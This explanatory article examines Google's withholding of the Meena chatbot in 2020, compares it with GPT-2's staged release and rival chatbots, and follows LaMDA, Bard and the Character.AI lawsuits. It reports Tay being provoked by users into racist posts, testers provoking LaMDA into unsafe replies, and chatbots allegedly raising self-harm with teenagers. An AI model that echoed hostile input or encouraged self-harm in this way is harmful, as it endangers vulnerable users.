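# Google's decision not to release the Meena chatbot in 2020

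## What was Meena, and what did Google hold back?

Meena was an open-domain chatbot, a program meant to converse about any subject, that Google Research announced on 28 January 2020. Most chatbots of the time handled a narrow range of requests and did badly outside it. In Google's own tests, Meena scored far above its rivals. Google published a research paper and sample conversations but did not let outsiders talk to the program, citing the challenges of safety and bias. Almost three years later, OpenAI's ChatGPT turned programs of this kind into a mass product, and people have argued about Google's decision since.

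The project began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer at YouTube, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 report that draws on accounts from current and former employees. The Meena paper lists him as first author under the name Daniel Adiwardana. *Bot Comic*, a short item on Meena from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives his full name as Daniel De Freitas Adiwardana.

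### How the chatbot worked

Meena was trained on public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) treated each discussion as a tree, with an opening message at the root and replies branching off it, so that any path down the tree made a conversation. They took training examples from these paths, each pairing a response with up to seven preceding messages as context. They removed messages that were very short or very long, contained a link, came from an account with "bot" in its name, or were flagged by a commercial text classifier as potentially unsafe or offensive. When they removed a message, they also removed all the replies beneath it. This left 867 million pairs, or 40 billion words.

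Google then trained a neural network on those pairs for 30 days, using 2,048 cores of its own AI chips. The network had 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 1.7 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-2. Its encoder processed the context, and its much deeper decoder produced the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Training had a single aim, to lower the network's perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ … pₙ to the tokens that people wrote, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely options. The best version of Meena reached 10.2 on text it had not seen in training. Lowering perplexity means predicting more accurately what people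 write on social media, whether or not it is true or kind.

A trained network like this supplies only probabilities, and its builders have to decide how to turn them into a sentence. A standard method, beam search, searches directly for highly probable sentences, but with Meena it produced dull and repetitive ones. When Meena was asked why it liked the ocean, most of the top answers were close variants of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Google used a simpler method, in which the program drew 20 complete replies at random, roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities, and sent the one the network rated most probable. The random draw adds variety, and the ranking removes the wilder results.

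### How Google scored it

Google devised its own measure of chatbot quality, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Human judges decided whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. A reply that makes no sense also counts as not specific. SSA is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific. Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times, made sense in 72% of its replies and was specific in 40%, so its SSA was 56%.

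Judges rated replies for specificity as well as sensibleness because evasive programs do well on sensibleness alone. Adiwardana's team built a dummy bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, judges found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, so its SSA, the average of the two scores, was 35%.

The main test was interactive. Crowd workers chatted with a bot about anything they liked, for 14 to 28 turns, and labelled each of its replies, with about 100 conversations for most bots. Mitsuku and Microsoft's XiaoIce had no free interface that Google could plug into, so company volunteers held those conversations on the public web apps and crowd workers judged the transcripts. Adiwardana and colleagues give these results:

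| Speaker | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena (full) | – | – | 79% |
| Meena (base) | – | – | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

(For Meena, the paper shows the two components only on charts and gives a number only for their average. Cleverbot's 56% comes from unrounded figures.) The base version is the network with the 20-sample method described above. For the full version, Google limited each draw to the 40 most likely tokens, which raised the score to 74%, and added a rule that discards replies repeating earlier ones, which raised it to 79%.

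The researchers were most excited to find that SSA rose as perplexity fell. Across eight versions of the network that differed in size, design and length of training, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in score (R² = 0.93). This was useful because a computer can calculate perplexity in moments, while human judging is slow. The correlation also suggested that better prediction alone might be enough to reach the human score of 86%, though the researchers conceded that the trend may not hold at lower perplexities.

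Two days after the announcement, The Register's *Google says its latest chatbot is the most human-like ever* advised taking the scores with a large pinch of salt, because Google had invented the scoring system it won under. Facebook's *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (April 2020), which introduced a rival called Blender, made more specific complaints. It pointed out that the logged conversations were with Google employees who knew which bot they were talking to (some open with "Hi Meena!"). Google had also not released the exact wording of the SSA questions. Adiwardana's team acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to XiaoIce, which Microsoft had designed for long-term engagement. These problems don't seem enough to explain Meena's 23-point lead over the next-best bot, and I can find no critic who argued that Meena was worse than the bots in that table. But its lead was brief.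 When Facebook had judges compare Meena's published conversations with Blender's, they preferred the best version of Blender 75% of the time.

### What the paper reports about safety

Little of the paper is about safety. One classifier screened the training data. Another screened the full version's replies during the evaluation, removing candidates that were potentially sensitive or toxic "for publication". The 79% score and the published conversations therefore don't show how the network behaved without that filter. They also don't show how it responded to people trying to provoke bad replies, because Google never encouraged testers to do so.

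Neither the main text nor the appendices give a rate of toxic replies, a test for bias or a count of how often the filter intervened. The appendices contain sample conversations, replies to 60 prompts and some extra charts. The team removed "a few potentially sensitive conversations" before drawing the samples at random, and the paper does not specify how many or which speakers were involved. In one exchange in the main text, a tester wrote of being depressed and asked for cheering up, and Meena got stuck on a joke about being outstanding in a field, repeating it in ever stranger forms. The paper treats this only as a problem of repetition.

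Tools available at the time could measure how often a chatbot gave offensive replies. The Facebook team gave a small 90-million-parameter model discussions from Reddit and ran its replies through a safety classifier. The classifier flagged 17.8% of the model's replies, compared with 18.5% of human replies. After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on cleaner conversations, the model's share fell to 9.5%. These figures can't be applied to Meena, which was a different model trained on different data, and the classifier makes mistakes. But they show that a network trained on social media can be about as offensive as the people it imitates. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the team also warned that filtering the training data is not enough, because such models tend to copy their current context, which a hostile user can supply.

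SSA could not have reliably caught the problem. Suppose a user sneers at some ethnic group and the bot joins in with a detailed insult of its own. The reply makes sense and is specific to the conversation, so it earns full marks on both questions. Judges were supposed to reject replies that were confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, but an insult doesn't have to be any of these. A judge might happen to mark down a false stereotype as a factual error. The score even works slightly against caution, because a polite refusal to discuss the subject would fit many conversations and so would probably count as sensible but not specific. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) notes more generally that the usual ways of scoring chatbots for human-likeness or engagement do not directly take safety into account.

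### What Google published and what it withheld

Adiwardana and Luong (2020) stated the decision in two sentences near the end of a blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. They called safety and bias "a key focus area" and wrote that, given the challenges, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". Such a demo would have let outsiders chat with Meena through a page or app that Google ran. Google was still weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the checkpoint, the saved parameters with which others could run the model themselves, and "may choose to make it available in the coming months".

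Google refused to release a demo for the time being but left open whether to release the checkpoint. Dinan and colleagues offer a possible explanation. The people who can run a checkpoint mostly know how such models work and fail, whereas a demo can reach a general audience with quite different expectations. Even so, the choice seems backwards in one respect, because a developer can cap a demo's users, set an age limit and withdraw access, but cannot recall a checkpoint. Which release is riskier depends on whether one worries more about startling the public or about uses nobody can supervise, and the blog post does not specify which risks Google had in mind.

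As far as the public record shows, Google never released the Meena checkpoint. In April 2020 the Facebook researchers noted that neither the model nor the fixed set of prompts Google had used for part of its testing was available. Dinan's team found the same in July 2021. In March 2022 the survey *A Roadmap for Big Model* counted it as a big drawback that Google had not opened the code and that no other group could reproduce the results. In November 2022, *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* tested Blender instead because Meena was still not available to the public. By then Google had moved on to a successor, LaMDA.

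Google did not give the public a demo of Meena in 2020. It published transcripts of about 100 conversations per bot on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its blog post included an illustration of a chat. Facebook's comparison of Meena with Blender depended on those transcripts. But nobody outside Google could ask Meena new questions, which testing its safety would have required. Press reports at the time were mostly right about the lack of a demo. The Register wrote that Google was holding off for now while it assessed safety and bias, and ETCentric's *Google Debuts Chatbot with Natural Conversational Ability* (2020) relayed an MIT Technology Review report that there would be no public demo until Google had vetted the model.

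### The refusal inside Google

The research team and the company disagreed about releasing Meena, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020 and co-wrote the paper. The blog post reads as though they agreed. Nemade later told reporters, in a story carried by Fox Business, that the team had wanted to release Meena, if only in a limited form as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leadership rejected the proposal on the grounds that the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness.

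In 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced those seven principles for the company's AI work. Employees had protested against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract to use AI to identify and track potential drone targets, and Google had dropped the project. The principles include avoiding unfair bias, being accountable to people, and building and testing systems for safety.

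Employees who worried about chatbots also had in mind Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 that was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Users provoked it into posting racist and sexist messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and it denied the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Meena differed from Tay in that its parameters stayed fixed after training, so users could not have retrained it by talking to it, though they could still have steered it within a single conversation.

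Nemade was close to the events, and the blog post gives the same two reasons for withholding the demo. Still, the account is one person's recollection, published three years later, when ChatGPT had made the refusal look like a missed opportunity. Google did not contradict it. A spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years", which may have included reasons beyond the principles. Neither Nemade nor the spokesman, as quoted, named a test that Meena had failed or a standard it needed to meet.

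## How did the decision differ from the staged release of GPT-2?

Nemade pointed to OpenAI's release of GPT-2 as the pattern for a limited release of Meena. GPT-2 is a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI used a staged release, publishing the model in four steps from the smallest version to the largest and looking for signs of harm along the way. The process took nearly nine months and ended 12 weeks before Google announced Meena.

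### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI was worried that other people would misuse GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications*, its announcement of 14 February 2019, named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with the training data and training code, and published a version less than a tenth of the size.

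In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, to give the field time to discuss what to do. It promised only to talk about the strategy again in six months. In May, it updated the announcement with a plan to release larger versions one at a time.

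| 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text, technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a first attempt at detecting them |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release, legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Detector for GPT-2's text, notes on its biases |

(OpenAI's early posts gave the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

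OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research institutions also studied the full model before its public release. Cornell University looked at whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect its output after fine-tuning.

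Some of the results were worrying. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of readers in one Cornell group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The GPT-2 result is less impressive than it sounds because a person had chosen which samples to show. The Middlebury researchers showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% accuracy.

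OpenAI was reassured that the full version of GPT-2 wrote only slightly more credible text than the version before it. People surveyed by Cornell rated the text's credibility at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full version. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This finding is mostly about the smaller versions, because OpenAI reported it on the day it released the full model, 5 November according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

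By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, the delay had become less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models after that. OpenAI completed the staged release partly to give the field a full example of the process.

### Where the two decisions differ

| | GPT-2 | Meena |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Misuse by other people | "Safety and bias", without details |
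| What outsiders received at first | Smallest version, with code | Paper and transcripts |
| Timetable | Public discussion after six months; staged plan from May | Possible release of the checkpoint "in the coming months" |
| Evidence about risk | Partners' studies, detection rates, checks for misuse and bias | No rate of offensive replies, no test for bias |
| How it ended | Full version public in November 2019 | No demo or checkpoint |

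Neither Google nor OpenAI promised to release its full model when announcing it. Google wrote that it might release Meena's checkpoint "to help advance research in this area". The Quint's *Google Has Made a New Chatbot Called Meena* quoted this and took it to mean that the chatbot would roll out within months. OpenAI, however, released a working model on the day it announced GPT-2, and then kept reporting what it and its partners had found.

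The harms overlap more than they appear to in the table, since OpenAI also feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce biased language in bulk. But Google's phrase, "safety and bias in the models", seems to refer more to what Meena might say to a well-meaning person than to users' intentions.

If Google was worried about offensive replies, releasing smaller versions of Meena first would not have helped much. Smaller versions of GPT-2 wrote less convincing text, so OpenAI could measure how much each larger version added to the danger. But a smaller chatbot isn't necessarily less offensive. Facebook's small Reddit-trained model was about as offensive as the people it imitated. Google would have done better to stage the release by audience, starting with a small group of invited testers and adding more people as it learned how the chatbot behaved.

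Size doesn't explain the difference either. Meena was larger than the full GPT-2, which was already public, but it wasn't more dangerous for every purpose. GPT-2 was better suited to writing fake news articles because it could stay coherent for a page or more, while Meena could write at most 128 tokens at a time. Meena would probably have been better at passing for a person in a chat, though anyone with enough skill could turn the public GPT-2 into a chatbot, and Microsoft had already built one using GPT-2's design.

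### What Microsoft and Facebook did

Microsoft's chatbot, DialoGPT, is the closest parallel to Meena, because its developers also worried about offensive replies. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained it on 147 million exchanges from Reddit and warned in *DialoGPT* that it might agree with unethical or offensive statements. They released the model but held back the code that turns its probabilities into replies, citing "occasional toxic outputs". Anyone who wanted to chat with DialoGPT had to supply that code or get an invitation to a demo with toxicity controls. Yet Zhang's team gave the offensive replies as a major reason for releasing the model, because they wanted other researchers to study the problem and find ways to reduce it, whereas Google withheld Meena over much the same worry.

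Microsoft's decision to hold back the code for generating replies did little to stop Google's researchers from using DialoGPT. For the tests that Meena won, Adiwardana and colleagues downloaded the 762-million-parameter DialoGPT and adapted another group's code to generate its replies. They could not reproduce Microsoft's method of re-ranking possible replies to weed out bland ones, because it needed a second model that Microsoft had not released, so DialoGPT may have scored lower than it could have. Outside researchers could not run similar tests on Meena because Google did not release it.

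Facebook was the most open with its chatbot. In April 2020 it released Blender in three sizes, the largest with 9.4 billion parameters, along with code for fine-tuning and testing it. Facebook's paper *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* called releasing models "the most reliable way to enable full insight into their capabilities".

In February 2020, before Blender came out, Jack Clark compared several of these strategies in *Curve-fitting conversation with Meena*, in the newsletter Import AI. Clark was OpenAI's policy director and had co-written the GPT-2 announcement, so this was not a neutral view. Clark described OpenAI's staging and Microsoft's attempt to limit opportunistic misuse of DialoGPT, and mentioned that NVIDIA had alluded to a larger language model, Megatron, without releasing any part of it. Clark called Google's approach "a different release strategy" but did not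 say it was better or worse than the others.

### What outsiders could learn about Meena

Facebook had only Google's published conversations to use in comparing Blender with Meena. It collected 100 conversations for each version of Blender under similar rules. Judges then read one Blender conversation and one Meena conversation side by side and chose either which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation or which one sounded more human. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of Blender won 75% to 25% on the first question and 65% to 35% on the second.

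Judges also compared each chatbot's conversations with conversations between two people that Google had published. They preferred Blender's to the human ones 49% of the time, and Meena's 28% of the time. Facebook's researchers warned against reading this as near-human ability, because short conversations hide many of a chatbot's faults.

Facebook could not fix several weaknesses in its comparison of Blender with Meena. Google had left some conversations out of the published set, and its testers had known they were talking to Meena. Much of Blender's lead also depended on a setting that forced it to write at least 20 tokens per reply. Without that minimum, the same network only tied with Meena on the first question and lost 46% to 54% on the second. Blender's replies averaged 21 tokens with the minimum, compared with 10 for Meena and 18 for people talking to each other. If Facebook had had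 Meena's checkpoint, it could have applied the same minimum to Meena and seen whether the gap closed.

Other researchers could repeat the judging, and *LEGOEval* (2021), which introduced a set of tools for testing chatbots, did so with similar results. Its 114 judgements favoured Blender by 72% to 28% on the first question and 68% to 32% on the second. This makes it less likely that Facebook's judges were unusual, but it can't correct for any flaws in the conversations themselves.

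The transcripts also covered few kinds of conversation. For *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, two annotators sorted 50 of Meena's conversations by type, and both labelled 44 of them as small talk. Both also labelled 49 of 50 conversations between people as small talk, so the cause was probably the instruction to chat about anything rather than a limitation of Meena. To test a chatbot on 16 kinds of conversation, such as breaking bad news and settling a conflict, the researchers needed one they could talk to, so they used Blender. Judges preferred a human partner to Blender in almost every case, but it is unknown how Meena would have done.

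Blender's release let outsiders look for faults of this kind. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022), a study of weaknesses in Blender's successor, lists several in the original, such as echoing the user, forgetting earlier conversations and giving wrong information. Facebook also used Blender as the baseline in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), where it tried to make models that were safer but just as engaging. This shows that a company could work on the problem after a release, though not that the release helped, since Facebook could have done the same work in private.

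### The case against each approach

Critics of OpenAI mostly accused it of exaggerating. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language were largely hostile, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media attention. An open letter in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, asked OpenAI to release the model. According to Wikipedia's article *GPT 2*, the letter compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had done society little harm because everyone knew it existed.

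The Gradient also published a defence, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which rejected the Photoshop comparison on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The absence of known misuse by November can't settle the argument, because it is consistent both with the critics' view and with the possibility that withholding the most capable version had worked.

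Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of its own model, Grover, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that OpenAI's intentions were good but that the fanfare might not have been warranted. Clark replied that AI developers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. His argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, but it doesn't quite answer Etzioni, who objected to the publicity rather than the precedent.

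A staged release also depends on who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, points out that outside testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board choose the testers. Even so, it recommends outside audits during a staged release.

People complained that nobody could check Google's reasons. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Meena produced something offensive in one reply out of ten or one in ten thousand, so they couldn't judge whether withholding it was prudent or excessive. An engineer at the chatbot company Rasa, writing for VentureBeat in 2020, hoped Google would release the model and its training data so that others could build something practical. The engineer also thought few people would let Meena talk to their users while Google was being so careful. Without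 any figures, the engineer was judging the risk from Google's caution alone.

In Google's defence, even partial access can end in a leak. Solaiman's later paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that was at first available only through its developer's hosted service, but whose parameters leaked 12 days later. The risk of a leak was a good reason for Google to keep Meena's checkpoint private, but not to exclude every independent tester. Google could have let a few researchers question Meena on Google's own computers, or published the rate of offensive replies, without releasing the model's parameters.

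## What became of the technology between Meena and Bard?

By 2022, Google had developed Meena into a much larger chatbot called LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), and that year it published a rate of unsafe replies. It let small groups of outsiders try LaMDA that August, and in March 2023 it opened Bard, a general chatbot built on LaMDA. By then, the two researchers who had pushed hardest for a release had left Google and launched their own chatbot service.

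### The refusals after Meena

After Google decided not to release Meena in 2020, Noam Shazeer joined De Freitas's project. Shazeer was a veteran Google engineer who had helped invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind Meena, GPT-2 and most later language models. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA.

De Freitas and Shazeer kept asking Google to let people use the chatbot. According to people who spoke to reporters for Fox Business, they wanted to give outside researchers access, then to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. More than 500 million people a month used Assistant for tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer users' questions, but executives would not allow a public demo. They turned the pair down several times, at least once saying that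 the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

The public first heard of LaMDA on 18 May 2021, at Google's annual developer conference. Pichai played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions, first as Pluto and then as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared the conversations only days earlier. VentureBeat's *Google demos LaMDA, a next generation AI for dialogue* reported that Pichai told the audience LaMDA was "still early research" and could give nonsensical answers. As with Meena, outsiders saw examples that Google had chosen but could not question the model themselves.

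Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that November. Shazeer later said in an interview that they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

### How LaMDA tackled the problems cited for Meena

The research paper, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), came out in January 2022, after both men had left. It described three versions of the model, the largest with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. The model was trained on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena. Half of the training data was conversation from public forums, and the rest included Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code.

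The team did not expect size alone to make LaMDA safe. Its initial training, like Meena's, rewarded only accurate prediction of text that included both safe and unsafe passages. So the team drew on Google's AI Principles to write a list of rules. These required LaMDA to avoid content that could cause harm (including medical and financial advice), slurs and stereotypes about groups of people, and misinformation.

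People then held about 8,000 short conversations with a version of LaMDA that had no safety filter. Some conversations were ordinary, some dealt with sensitive subjects, and in some the testers tried to provoke a bad reply. Three crowd workers checked each reply against the rules. Of the 48,348 replies, 6,538 (13.5%) did not count as safe. Ordinary users would probably have seen a lower rate, because many of these testers were trying to provoke bad replies.

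The team fine-tuned LaMDA on these ratings so that it could predict them for its own replies. It drafts several candidates, estimates how likely each one is to be safe, and discards any that fall below a threshold. It ranks the remaining candidates by this formula, where P is the predicted probability that a human judge would give the reply that label:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

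LaMDA sends the candidate reply with the highest total predicted rating. The full version of Meena had also filtered its replies, but ranked them only by probability. The LaMDA team also used the predicted ratings to select 800,000 good conversational turns from its training data, then fine-tuned the model on them to improve the candidates it generated.

To reduce false statements, the team trained LaMDA to look things up. After drafting a reply, it could query a search system, a calculator and a translator, then rewrite the reply or search again. When one of the researchers asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was famous decades before her first solo exhibitions. LaMDA searched for both names, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arranging.

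### What the tests found

For the safety test, the researchers held back 1,458 turns from the provocative conversations and had each version of LaMDA reply to them. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of three crowd workers judged that it complied. The second test measured what the team called groundedness. Each version replied to 784 turns from conversations on a variety of topics, and crowd workers picked out the replies that made factual claims. The score is the percentage of those replies whose claims a known source supported. Thoppilan and colleagues give these results:

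| Version | Parameters | Safety | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 2 billion | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| Initial training only | 8 billion | 87.5% | 47.1% |
| Initial training only | 137 billion | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety | 137 billion | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| Full LaMDA, with lookup | 2 billion | 93.8% | 53.0% |
| Full LaMDA, with lookup | 8 billion | 93.5% | 64.6% |
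| Full LaMDA, with lookup | 137 billion | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Fine-tuning improved LaMDA's safety far more than size did. It cut the largest model's unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%, and even the smallest fine-tuned model was safer than the largest one without fine-tuning. Outsiders don't have such figures for Meena, so they can't tell how much safer LaMDA was.

A rate of 4.8% is still about one unsafe reply for every 21 provocations. If LaMDA had gone into Google Assistant and 1% of Assistant's 500 million users had provoked it once a month, it would have given about 240,000 unsafe replies a month at that rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the replies are. The score doesn't measure this, because a rude joke and instructions for self-harm each count as one failure.

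The published examples are also mixed. When asked how to poison a girlfriend, the model without fine-tuning discussed whether anyone could prove it, while the fine-tuned model replied, "Don't poison her. What's the problem?" But when someone wrote of feeling depressed, the model without fine-tuning suggested a walk, a friend and, if those failed, a psychiatrist, while the fine-tuned model recommended watching stand-up comedy. The rule against medical advice may have contributed to this, but one example isn't enough to tell.

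Groundedness remained LaMDA's weaker score. More than a quarter of its factual replies had no support in a known source, and the researchers noted that even a supported claim can be wrong. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly told a user that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the moon, but two replies later it said he had brought back moon rocks.

The researchers admitted many limits. LaMDA still scored far below human crowd workers on both measures. The people who tested and rated its safety were all in the United States, and they tended to find common problems and miss rare ones. The lookup method had worked only for simple questions of fact, and Google Research's *LaMDA*, the blog post about the paper, called it "very early work". The safety score also left out harm that builds up over time, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot. The researchers described their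 work as a recipe from which Google could eventually make versions fit for particular products.

### A limited release in 2022

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, told reporters that Google had considered releasing a version of the chatbot at its conference in May 2022. He said Google dropped the plan once his conclusion began causing controversy inside the company. Google replied that his concerns had no merit, and fired him that July for breaking its data-security policies. No one else has publicly confirmed his account of the dropped release, and he had an obvious interest in it. Google did use the May conference to announce a second version of LaMDA and an app for trying it, AI Test Kitchen, which it opened to employees first, so the controversy may only have limited a release.

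Google began opening its AI Test Kitchen app to the public on 25 August 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). People had to request access, and Google admitted small groups of Android users in the United States before iPhone users. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* described three guided demos: one in which LaMDA described a place the user named, one in which it listed the steps toward a goal the user gave it, and one in which it chatted only about dogs. In a post quoted in *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022), Google warned that the demos "aren't finished products" and pointed to "key safety improvements" in LaMDA.

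Google opened this release to one group of users at a time, two and a half years after refusing to allow a demo of Meena. The release was so narrow that outsiders could learn little from it about how LaMDA would handle open conversation. Three weeks later, on 16 September, Character.AI opened its own chatbots to the public, and users could talk to them about many subjects besides dogs.

### ChatGPT and Bard

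OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone in a supported country could sign up and use it for free, and it attracted more than a million users within a week. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google first gave Bard to selected testers, then opened a waiting list to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, describing the chatbot as an experiment.

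Bard made a factual error before the public could use it. In an example that Google published with the announcement, the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken such a picture in 2004 with the Very Large Telescope in Chile. Reporters pointed out the error on 8 February, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Fox Business noted that Microsoft's preview of Bing also contained factual errors.

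The size of Bard's model may explain the error. Google launched Bard with what it called a lightweight version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power. In the 2022 LaMDA tests, the smaller fine-tuned models were nearly as safe as the largest one but supported fewer of their claims, and the smallest supported only 53%. This is only a possible explanation, because Google did not publish the size or scores of Bard's model and had a year after the tests to improve it.

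Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one Google employee had called Bard "a pathological liar" after testing it, and that another had asked the company in an internal message not to launch it. Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team that reviewed Google's AI against the company's principles, had overruled members of her team who judged that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

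The technology may have finally met Google's standard, or Google may have lowered the standard. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Google had worked on safety for three years, its own measurements showed progress, and it told reporters that LaMDA had improved on both safety and accuracy. Bard's famous mistake was also an error about astronomy, not the kind of safety or bias problem over which Google had withheld Meena.

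The timing suggests that Google changed its standard for release. LaMDA did not become reliable in the ten weeks between ChatGPT's release and Bard's announcement. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to try Bard even if it wasn't perfect. That argument is about the market, and it could have justified a limited demo of LaMDA earlier. Google never published the standard that Meena, LaMDA or Bard had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how much it changed. The better model probably made the launch easier to defend, but Google launched when it did because of ChatGPT.

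### Character.AI and the lawsuits

De Freitas and Shazeer built Character.AI on technology similar to LaMDA, which stayed at Google. Users create chatbots, give them personalities and talk to them. Early chatbots imitated figures such as Socrates or played stock roles such as a psychologist. By January 2024, the site had 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them aged 16 to 30.

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after a months-long emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the service lacked proper safeguards and that its makers had designed it to be addictive. Two Texas families sued in December 2024, and one alleged that a 17-year-old had begun to self-harm after a chatbot brought up the subject.

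Garcia's complaint alleged that Google had earlier refused to release LaMDA over safety concerns, and that Character.AI's founders had left to release similar technology without Google's restrictions. Google responded that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had played no part in designing or running its service. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including some against Google. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish them.

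No court has tested those claims at trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several related ones on undisclosed terms. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that it had endangered children. Pennsylvania sued the company in May over chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors. Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025.

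The families in these cases describe attachments that grew over months. The LaMDA researchers had left this kind of gradual harm out of their safety score, and a chatbot could cause it even after passing a test of single replies. These cases don't show that Google foresaw such harm when it withheld Meena, which did not let users build their own companions.

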